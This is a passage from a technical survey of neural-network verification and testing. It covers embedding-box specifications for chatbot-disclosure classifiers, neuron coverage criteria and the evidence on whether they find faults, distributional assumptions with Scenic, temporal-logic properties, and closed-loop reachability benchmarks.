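The permitted movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in 10 microseconds. If each proof covered that distance on either side of a starting point, it would take 500 proofs to cover a one-centimetre line and 125 million to cover a one-centimetre cube, not counting any rotation of the camera.

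The benchmark also treats the pixels as independent. Its designers render the images in advance, record each pixel's lowest and highest value during the movement, and let each pixel take any value in its range. A proof remains valid as long as the ranges include every image from the movement. But the six counterexamples may be mixtures that no camera position produces, like the image with pixels 0.6 and 0.5 above. Checking whether the network really fails would require rendering images along the movement and running the network on them.

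A verifier could in principle bound the projection itself, as DeepG does for rotation. This is difficult because a pixel can jump straight from a table's colour to the wall's when the camera moves past the table's edge. DeepG relies on a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change, and no such limit exists here. With a realistic renderer, the verifier would also have to bound the calculations for shadows and reflections.

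### Sentences as boxes of numbers

Text has no pixels to rotate, and replacing a word with a synonym is a jump instead of a gradual change. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the safeNLP benchmark, therefore work with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences so that similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. One of their two datasets concerns questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other concerns medical queries, where a chatbot could give harmful advice. For each dataset, a small network sorts the sentences into a positive and a negative class. Producing a specification takes four steps:

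1. Start with a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Produce variants with the same meaning. Some have altered characters or words, and others are complete rewordings by a language model called Vicuna.
3. Turn each variant into an embedding, which in this benchmark has 30 numbers, using a model called Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, with one range for each of the 30 numbers. The network must classify every point in the box as positive.

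The networks have one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters. Their training included a search for errors inside such boxes, but when α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances in 2026, they proved only 418 and refuted the other 662 (61%).

This does not mean that the networks misclassify some rewording of 61% of the sentences, because a counterexample may lie where no sentence with the same meaning, or no sentence at all, has its embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a question had two variants, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are far from both variants. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the variants of one question occupy only a few points in it.

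The proofs also cover only the small classifier and leave out the largest component, Sentence-BERT, which computes the sentence embeddings. If a user phrases the question in a way that is missing from the variants, its embedding may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

### Measuring the gap between the set and the real changes

If any of these sets omits images that occur in reality, a proof guarantees less than it seems to. If it includes images that cannot occur, or whose correct label has changed, any proof is still valid, but the verifier may reject a network that has no relevant fault.

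Wong and Kolter offer a way to measure omissions. They take a real pair, consisting of an image x and its changed version x̃, and search the generator's set for the image closest to x̃. The set passes with error δ if

there is an x′ ∈ S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between images, such as the mean squared error. They call this the "necessary subset" property. Developers can test it on pairs that they kept out of training. The condition for local robustness passes with δ = 0 for any change within its bound, because its set contains every such image exactly.

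A second measure, "sufficient likelihood", requires the generator to produce the real changes with high probability when z is random. The table shows the errors for the closest image and for an average random one. These errors are not comparable between rows because the images differ.

| Change | Error of the closest image | Average error of a random image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, moving and slanting MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
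| Common damage to CIFAR-10 images | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting of real rooms | 0.006 | 0.049 |

Wong and Kolter prove that both errors become small if the generator is trained well enough, though they note that real generators may not reach the theoretical limit. The errors in the first column are small but not zero, so the real image x̃ lies near the set rather than inside it, and a proof about the set does not cover it.

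One remedy is to add a margin by requiring the classifier to tolerate any further change as large as the remaining gap between the generated and real images. Suppose the closest generated image differs from the real one by up to 0.05 in each pixel. The classifier then needs local robustness at ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, around every generated image. Even at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks with certified training passed on barely a third of the test images. Another remedy is to enlarge the range of z, but this also admits more extreme images.

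A generator can reproduce every real change and still produce images that have lost their meaning, such as a traffic sign behind fog too thick to read it through, and neither measure detects this. The specification would still require the original label. Looking at random samples helps little, because a verifier searches for the worst image in the set, which may be very rare. With images, a person can at least look at the counterexample and decide whether the network or the specification is wrong.

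A counterexample from safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers that nobody can read as a sentence. A developer can instead test the boxes with real sentences, by holding back some rewordings of each question and counting how many fall outside its box. The developer can also check for the opposite fault by counting sentences from the negative class that fall inside. If even one does, the specification requires the wrong answer for a real sentence, and no network that classifies that sentence correctly can satisfy it.

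## Coverage criteria and assumptions about the inputs

Developers test a network where they cannot verify it, and they need a way to decide when they have tested enough. A coverage criterion is a list of requirements for a set of tests T. Each requirement r has the form

there is a test x ∈ T with r(x)

and the coverage of T is the share of the requirements that it meets. The specifications in the earlier sections limit what a network may do, but a coverage criterion does not. A network could answer every test wrongly, and the tests would still have 100% coverage.

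Seshia and colleagues include coverage in their taxonomy because engineers who design digital circuits write their coverage goals as formal specifications. These engineers check circuits largely by simulation, and a coverage goal might be that at least one test fills a memory buffer. In SystemVerilog, a common language for circuit design, an engineer writes "assert" before a condition that must always hold and "cover" before one that at least one test must reach. If no test has reached a goal, a solver can look for an input that does, or prove that none exists. In 2018 Seshia and colleagues thought such goals could play a similar role for neural networks, but considered it still unclear what the goals should be.

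### Counting active neurons

For ordinary software, a common measure is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. This is nearly useless for a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of their networks a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting neurons:

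NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold, such as 0. The formula printed in the paper has "for all" where "for some" was evidently intended. As printed, it would count only neurons that every test activates, instead of those that at least one test activates.

Two tests are enough to reach 100% neuron coverage of the loan network at t = 0. An applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 activates the first hidden unit (h1 = 0.2), and one with income 0.4 and debt 0.6 activates the second (h2 = 0.2). But both applicants have g = 0, so the tests cannot reveal that the network refuses some members of group 1 whom it would approve in group 0. At t = 0.25, the same two tests have 0% coverage.

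Pei and colleagues also built a tool that generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree. It then adjusts the image both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks disagree, at least one is usually wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a driving network steered towards a guardrail after the tool slightly darkened the image.

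### Finer criteria

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues proposed several finer criteria under the name DeepGauge. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give the formulas. One first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

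KMNC(T) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training value, and L the set that some test pushes below their lowest, then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

Strong activation coverage uses only the upper side, |U| / |N|.

Suppose both hidden units of the loan network ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and k = 4. The two tests above reach only the lowest section of each unit, so KMNC is 25%. Six applicants with score differences of ±0.4, ±0.6 and ±0.8 raise it to 100%, and all six can belong to group 0. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 25%, because no ReLU output is below 0 and h1 never exceeds 1. Only h2 can leave its range. For example, it is 1.1 for an applicant with income 0, debt 1 and g = 1. This applicant is in group 1, but the network would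 refuse them in either group, so the test does not expose the unequal treatment.

Another criterion adapts a rule from aviation. For the most critical aircraft software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, a standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Youcheng Sun and colleagues transferred this to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. In their "sign-sign" version, two tests x₁ and x₂ cover the pair (a, b) if

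- the sign of a differs between x₁ and x₂
- every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign
- the sign of b differs

Here, a neuron's sign means the sign of its value before ReLU. In the loan network, the two hidden units' values before ReLU are negatives of each other, so no two tests can change the sign of only one unit, except when a test makes both values exactly zero. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because measuring coverage requires examining pairs of tests, and 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that measures both MC/DC and the DeepGauge criteria.

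Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares each test with the training data. Let a(x) be the list of neuron outputs for input x, taken from one or more layers. The method estimates how densely the training inputs x₁, …, xₘ populate the region around a(x):

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ))

K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. The surprise is −log f(x), so it is high when few training inputs produced similar outputs. A second version uses distances between the lists instead of a density. To obtain a coverage criterion, one sets a lower and an upper limit on the surprise, divides the interval into buckets and counts how many the tests reach.

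Surprise does not help in the loan network either. An applicant from group 1 with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 and an applicant from group 0 with income 0.5 and the same debt both produce h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0, so a criterion that uses only the hidden units cannot distinguish them.

Dividing a range into sections is arbitrary, and in 2023 Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, a criterion without sections or thresholds. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

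Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's test images 20 times, the lowest value for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

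### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

The errors DeepXplore found do not show that coverage is useful, because the tool searched for disagreement and coverage at once. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes mainly to the search for adversarial inputs.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link directly. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then correlated each set's neuron coverage with the share of its images on which the attack succeeded. Across the eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only two of the 64 correlations were strong and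 positive, and 33 were negative. The images also tended to be less natural in sets with higher coverage.

The experiment's design probably explains part of the negative correlation, because the added term competes with the attack. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images without the term and on 35% with the term at its highest weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against measuring the coverage of existing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, and they compare their result with earlier doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

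Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 and retrained each one with adversarial examples from each of three attacks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of the smallest input change that alters a network's decision. The comparison kept the test images fixed and varied the network, so it cannot show whether a test set with higher coverage would find more faults in a given network. It is evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a robust network. Networks whose coverage rose more after retraining also did not improve more in robustness.

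Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eight networks and three datasets. Retraining on coverage-guided examples made networks more robust against the method that produced the examples, but not against a standard gradient-based attack. Training on the gradient-based attack made them more robust against that attack, but not against the coverage-guided methods. The coverage-guided methods also changed the images more visibly, so it is less certain that the original labels still applied.

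Nearly all these studies treat adversarial examples as the faults to be found. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that developers also care about ordinary misclassifications and mistakes in the training code, and that researchers should judge criteria by those faults. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by inserting typical mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of these versions, and slightly altered images that had not changed the original network's decisions exposed 46. The difference of two is too small to rank the sets, but it doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' assumption that such altered images make a weak test set.

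Some researchers defend more selective criteria. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, count only the neurons that matter most for the network's decisions, and report that this helps to assess how much the inputs in a test set differ in meaning. Recent results suggest that coverage can measure this variety, which is a more modest goal than finding faults.

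### Language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments to language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They treated the outputs of each model's attention and feedforward modules as neurons and averaged them over the words of a text. The largest model they tested, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, is small by current standards.

The classification tests used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, along with two altered versions of the set. The first version contained small changes that did not affect the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How". The second contained changes that made the model fail, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detects faults, the second version should increase coverage much more than the first. The table shows the increases in percentage points for models of the type used in most chatbots.

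| Criterion | Added by harmless changes | Added by changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Across all models and criteria, texts that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than texts with harmless changes. Most of the increase came from the texts being new, whether or not the model got them wrong. In some models, a low threshold left almost no room for coverage to rise. In BERT, an older language model, the original texts already activated 99.9% of the neurons at t = 0.5.

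Coverage did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared real texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts. In 44 of 56 cases, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order. That order is open to dispute, since Kim, Humbatova and colleagues showed that 100 well-chosen test images, altered repeatedly, can produce almost the same pattern of neuron activity as the full test set.

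Coverage helped slightly as a guide for generating tests. Among 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 made the model fail. Keeping the altered texts that raised neuron coverage and altering them further produced 1,604 failures, and combining three criteria produced 2,045.

### Coverage of operating conditions

Testers can also measure coverage by counting conditions in the world instead of neurons. For the loan network, a criterion could require tests from both groups at low, middle and high incomes. This would correct the obvious omission in the two original tests, but it would not ensure that anyone notices the unequal treatment. Testers still need a specification to recognise a fault, even when good coverage brings the tests closer to it. The network approves an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 in either group, and the fault shows only if a tester checks dependency fairness on a pair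 close to the decision boundary.

For vehicles, the conditions come from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as "motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 80 km/h". Standards for automated driving sort these conditions into scenery (the type of road and its markings), environment (weather and light) and moving objects. Formally, the domain is a precondition on descriptions of scenes rather than pixels.

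Suppose a developer describes scenes by five parameters:

- weather: clear, rain, fog or snow
- light: day, dusk or night
- road: motorway, country road or city street
- object ahead: car, cyclist or pedestrian
- distance: near, medium or far

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations. With more parameters the number soon becomes unmanageable, so testers often settle for t-way coverage, which requires every combination of values of any t parameters to appear in at least one test. For t = 2, there are 102 pairs to cover, such as "fog and cyclist", and 12 well-chosen tests are enough. But those 12 tests cover at most 37% of the three-way combinations, so they may miss a failure that occurs only for distant pedestrians at night.

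Coverage of this kind treats common and rare conditions alike. A test set with one foggy night and one clear day covers both, but its error rate does not predict how often the system will fail on the road without an assumption about how often each condition occurs.

### Distributional assumptions

A distributional assumption states which inputs a network will receive and how often. Seshia and colleagues note that many guarantees in machine learning hold only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

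Some properties do not need a distribution over inputs. The bank's rule about high incomes and low debts holds for every applicant it covers, however rare, though its proof assumes that incomes and debts lie between 0 and 1. Equal approval rates between groups do need a full distribution, as does certified accuracy when it is used to estimate accuracy on future inputs.

With debt fixed at 0.5, the loan network treats applicants unequally if their incomes are between 0.5 and 0.6. These applicants make up 10% of the total if incomes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but 33% for the same network if incomes are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.7.

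A standard inequality limits how far such a figure can shift. If P is the assumed distribution, Q the real one and E any event, such as "the network is wrong", then

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Here it is 0.7, because 70% of the assumed incomes lie outside the real range. The actual shift of 23 percentage points is well within this limit, but a limit of 70 points is of little practical use. The inequality gives strong guarantees only when the two distributions are nearly the same, and for that someone has to know Q.

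### Scenic

For images, nobody can write a distribution over pixels by hand. Seshia and colleagues recommend describing the scene in a probabilistic programming language, in which a program can draw values at random. Their example became known as Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues developed at Berkeley. After a line that loads a map and a library of road users, a Scenic program could look like this:

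```
param weather = Discrete({'clear': 3, 'rain': 1})

ego = new Car
other = new Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 40)

require ego can see other
```

The first line makes clear weather three times as likely as rain. The next two lines put the test vehicle at a random place on the road and a second car between 5 and 40 metres ahead of it. Each run of the program samples one scene, and a simulator, acting as the rendering function, turns it into an image. The last line is a condition, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks it.

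Discarding scenes changes the distribution. A car placed 40 metres straight ahead on a bend will often land off the road, and Scenic rejects such scenes too. If bends make up 25% of the road and Scenic rejects half of the scenes there but none elsewhere, bends' share of the accepted scenes falls to 0.125 / 0.875, or about 14%. Anyone who wants bends to appear as often as they do on the real road has to correct for this.

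The same program can serve as an assumption or as a source of tests or training data. In an early experiment, Fremont and colleagues replaced 5% of a car detector's training images with generated pictures in which one car partly hid another. The detector improved on such pictures without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones.

A Scenic program states its assumptions explicitly, but they may still be false. Traffic data can support the ratio of clear to rainy weather. The uniform distribution over distances is harder to justify, because drivers do not choose their distances uniformly and they keep longer ones at higher speeds.

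### Detecting a violated assumption

A deployed system can check some assumptions on each input. If an applicant's income is 1.2 on the bank's scale, the input lies outside the domain of every proof. The system can detect this with a simple comparison and send the case to a person. A car can check whether the time of day and its position on a map fall within its operational design domain.

A single input can rarely show that an assumed distribution is wrong, because unusual inputs sometimes occur, so the check has to use many inputs. Suppose half of the applicants in the training data had debts larger than their incomes. Among 400 new applicants, we would expect about 200 to have such debts, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If 260 do, which is six standard deviations above the expected number, the population has almost certainly changed. By then the network has already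 decided 400 cases, and the test would miss any change that doesn't affect this proportion.

For images, developers usually monitor the network's own activity. They could use the quantities behind the coverage criteria to trigger an alarm when a neuron leaves its training range or when an input's surprise is high. In the language-model results, however, harmless changes pushed almost as many neurons out of their ranges as changes that caused errors, so an alarm based on those ranges would probably react more to unfamiliar wording than to mistakes.

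A monitor that estimates the probability of the image itself can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A monitor that rejects only improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

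### What to count in an image

Statement coverage works for programs partly because a statement is a natural unit, which a program either executes or does not. Yan and colleagues doubt that a neuron is comparable, because the meaning of an input may lie in the pattern of all activations together. Neuron coverage can also change when the network's behaviour does not. If the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network computes the same function, but the unit now exceeds a threshold of 0.5 wherever it used to exceed 0.05.

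Pei and colleagues illustrate the appeal of neuron coverage with a classifier for faces and cars. If one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, ordinary photographs will seldom activate both, so a picture of a red-nosed clown, which would activate both, could reveal an error. But they add that one cannot always assign such a meaning to a neuron. Neuron coverage also counts each neuron separately, so a picture of a nose and another of a red car would cover both neurons without any test that activates them together.

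A test set can also cover every value of every pixel without showing a pedestrian. In a greyscale image, each pixel has 256 possible values, so 256 single-shade images, from black through grey to white, are enough. Covering all pairs of values for two pixels takes at least 65,536 images, but these could all be random noise.

Learned features are a compromise. In Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' input domain coverage, a generative network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the criterion counts combinations of their values. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. Its units still depend on the training images, so a condition missing from those images may have no number of its own. Coverage also depends on the method chosen. When they used another published method to group the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by similarity, they got 40 clusters,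 so 40 images were enough for full coverage.

Scene parameters have clear meanings, but they cover only what someone thought to list. Pei and colleagues recall a crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a trailer because it was white against a bright sky and stood high above the road. With "truck" added to the objects, the five parameters above would describe that scene as "clear, day, country road, truck, near", and a test with a dark, low trailer would have covered the same combination. Once the crash had shown that colour and height matter, adding them would separate the two cases, but the list would still omit dirt on the lens, reflections and the pattern on a pedestrian's coat.

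## Temporal properties

A temporal property is a condition on a sequence of states or decisions. Bollig gives the example of a network that controls a machine, where a monitored variable that reaches a critical threshold must always fall back below it in the near future. No single state can violate this rule, because a high value is acceptable if it soon drops. The rule is still a trace property, but each run now has many steps.

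### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is the standard language for such rules. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply it to networks that act step by step. Their formulas begin with linear inequalities about the current state, such as "the speed is at most 30", and combine them with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. The main ones are:

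- ○φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step
- □φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step
- ψ U φ ("until"): φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that

Suppose an applicant from group 0 has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.7, applies to the loan network every month and pays off 0.05 of the debt between applications. The score difference starts at −0.2, rises by 0.05 a month and reaches zero in month 4. The network still refuses the applicant at zero, so it first approves them in month 5. "Eventually approved" is true, "always refused" is false, and "refused until the debt is lower than the income" is true.

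Each operator also has a bounded version. For example, ◇≤6 φ means that φ holds within six steps. "Approved within six months" is true for this applicant but false for an otherwise identical applicant from group 1, who is first approved in month 7. A bounded formula just abbreviates a finite list, in this case that φ holds now, or after one step, and so on up to six. An unbounded "eventually" has no such list, which makes it much harder to verify.

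The order of the operators matters too. □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring, while ◇□φ means that φ holds permanently from some step onwards.

### A numerical degree of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies the same operators to quantities that vary continuously and gives each operator a time interval. If D is the gap to the car in front and v is a car's own speed, a rule for keeping a safe distance for five seconds is

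□[0,5] (D − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0)

Bollig's rule, with "the near future" set to two seconds, becomes □(x ≥ γ → ◇[0,2] x < γ), where γ is the threshold.

STL can also measure how clearly a run satisfies a formula. The degree of satisfaction follows from a few rules:

- for a condition of the form m ≥ 0, the degree is m
- "not" reverses the sign
- "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger
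- "always" takes the smallest degree in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest
- for ψ U φ, one takes each moment in the interval, finds the smaller of φ's degree at that moment and ψ's lowest degree before it, and keeps the best result

Suppose a car's margin, D − 10 − 1.4v, is 27, 20, 12, 9 and 14 metres at five moments. The degree of "always" is the smallest of these, 9 metres. Because it is positive, the run satisfies the rule, and it would still do so if every margin shrank by less than 9 metres. A negative degree means a violation. Testers search for failures by repeatedly adjusting the starting state to lower the degree.

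The degree of satisfaction depends only on the worst moment, so a margin that briefly dips to 9 metres counts the same as one that stays at 9 metres throughout. It also depends on units. If a rule combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians, "and" compares two numbers that have no common scale, so someone has to choose a scale.

### Memory and feedback

Time can enter a verification problem in two places, one of which is the network itself. A recurrent network has a memory called the hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so its decision depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

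A network without memory can also produce connected decisions if its output changes its next input, an arrangement called a closed loop. In the example above, suppose each approval adds a loan of 0.2 to the applicant's debt. After the approval in month 5, the debt rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The applicant pays off 0.05, and the network refuses the next application in month 6. The next approval comes in month 9, when the debt is back at 0.45, and the cycle repeats. The decision in month 6 therefore depends on the decision in month 5.

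### Verifying networks with memory

Unrolling a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps turns it into an ordinary feedforward network, which has no memory. The unrolled network has one copy of the original per step, and each copy passes its hidden state to the next. Michael Akintunde and colleagues verified recurrent networks this way in 2019. The unrolled network grows with the number of steps, as does any error in the bounds.

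A small example from Hosseini and colleagues illustrates the second problem. At each step, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates a stored number z, which starts at 0:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

new z = max(0, z + y₁ − y₂)

The property is that z never exceeds 2. Interval bounds give y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0, so z might rise by 1 at each step. These bounds prove the property for two steps but not for three. The exact value of y₁ − y₂ is −2x₁ if x₂ is at least x₁, and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. It is never positive, so z stays at 0.

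Hosseini and colleagues therefore use interval bounds only as a first attempt. If these fail, they write the exact relation between successive steps as a mixed integer linear program. The bounds still help, because they show which ReLUs are always on or always off. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the solver can drop the "max" from y₂.

One comparison of this method with two earlier ones uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that wind can push off course. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property is that the craft tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps.

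| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues (unrolling) | Hosseini and Lomuscio (direct encoding) | Method of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 6 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 414 seconds | 26 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 8,649 seconds | 78 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 | Over 10,000 seconds | 1,392 seconds | 396 seconds |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the second method as about an order of magnitude for longer runs, but at ten steps it is 3.5 times here and about 4 times for the two larger tilt limits. The gain is much larger for the first few steps, where the interval bounds alone are sometimes enough.

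### Properties without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying bounded formulas is decidable for systems built from piecewise linear parts, but that verifying unbounded ones is not. No algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Each of the available methods works for some formulas:

| Formula | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | Find an inductive invariant in which φ holds | Find a violation within k steps |
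| Eventually φ | Show that φ occurs within k steps in every run | Find a loop in which φ never occurs, or an inductive invariant without φ |

An inductive invariant is a set that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. In the small example, "z = 0" is an inductive invariant because it holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. This proves that z stays below 2 forever, although interval bounds failed after two steps.

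The method searches for an invariant automatically by collecting the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a further step adds no new states. It can also search by starting with all conceivable states and applying the system's rules until every remaining state satisfies φ.

A loop can show that an "eventually" property is false, because a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat itself forever. The loan applicant's debt is 0.45 in month 5 and again in month 9, with refusals in between, so "eventually, the network always approves" is false.

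The printed algorithm for finding loops can report one that does not exist. It reports a loop as soon as the set of states possible at one step overlaps with the set possible at an earlier step, but the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 2 and grows by 1 at each step. The sets [0, 2] and [1, 3] overlap, yet no run repeats a state, and every run eventually reaches 10. The algorithm would wrongly report that "eventually at least 10" is false. Hosseini and colleagues used it on a pendulum that starts from an uncertain position and must eventually swing upright, so their refutations for the pendulum may be unreliable, though the flaw does not affect their proofs.

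The "always" property concerned a cart that balances a pole. A network with two layers of 16 units passed for every angle limit tested, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, in about 12 seconds or less, while a network with one layer of 16 units failed at every limit. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the tool found a proof at 4.5 degrees but timed out at 6 and 18 degrees, although the proof at 4.5 degrees implies the property at both larger limits. The printed formula limits the pole's lean in only one direction, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. Presumably, the formula should contain the angle's absolute value. The proofs hold for piecewise linear approximations of the cart and pole, since the true equations contain sines and cosines.

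In another experiment, two or four agents had to reach landmarks. The formulas were bounded versions of "always eventually" and "eventually always". The time needed grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues report that only "eventually always" held, but with their time bounds, any run that satisfies this formula also satisfies the other. The reported result therefore cannot be right, and they probably swapped the labels.

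Recurrent networks have not become a standard test case. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV support them, but Ladner and colleagues list no recurrent architectures for the 2026 contest.

### Reachability in a closed loop

Most work on closed-loop systems uses feedforward networks as controllers. The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for verifying such systems. The 2026 competition had four tools and twelve benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

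One benchmark is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another, and the car in front suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 + 1.4 × speed, the rule written in STL above. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the rule requires about 52 at the initial speed. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the gap, the car's own speed, the difference between the two speeds and two fixed settings, and outputs a commanded acceleration c. The car's actual acceleration a follows the command with a delay:

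da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The tools compute with sets of states instead of single runs:

1. The starting set contains every permitted combination of positions and speeds. The following car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, the lead car at 32 to 32.2, and neither is accelerating.
2. A bounding method like those used for local robustness encloses the network's outputs for all these states. This gives a set of possible commands.
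3. The network's command stays fixed for 0.1 seconds, so a second method can solve the equations of motion for that period without the network. It encloses the result for every combination of state and command. The lead car is still faster at first, so the gap grows slightly, to between about 79.2 and 100.2 metres.
4. The tool checks the rule for every moment of the period.
5. The new set of states becomes the starting set for the next period. After 50 rounds, five seconds have passed.

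If the sets satisfy the rule throughout, so does every run. If a set crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive.

Tools usually verify "eventually" properties by checking that the whole reachable set lies inside the goal at one moment. This is stricter than the formula, which lets different runs arrive at different times. In a benchmark where a vehicle must reach a goal within ten seconds, simulated runs arrive only at the last moment, so JuliaReach had to evaluate its reachable set at exactly ten seconds.

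The main difficulty is that each round starts from the previous round's enclosure and adds its own error. Suppose e is a car's deviation from the desired gap, and the controller halves it in each round by applying the correction u = −0.5e. If e lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that doesn't track how u depends on e can only bound the next deviation, e + u, between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten rounds its range is about ±58, although the true deviation is at most 0.001.

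The competing tools are therefore designed to preserve this dependence. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network with linear functions and combines them with polynomials that describe the car's motion. Some error remains and accumulates over the rounds. A benchmark with a pole on a cart requires 500 rounds, because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds.

All four tools proved the cruise-control property in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. However, the property is easy to satisfy. Under the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the braking and held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds, and would break the rule only after more than six. The proof mainly rules out the network making the car speed up.

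### Results of the 2026 competition

Some benchmarks contain several instances, and the tools did not all attempt the same ones. The table gives the number of verdicts in each tool's results and the times for three instances that several tools attempted. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and be in a goal region at the end.

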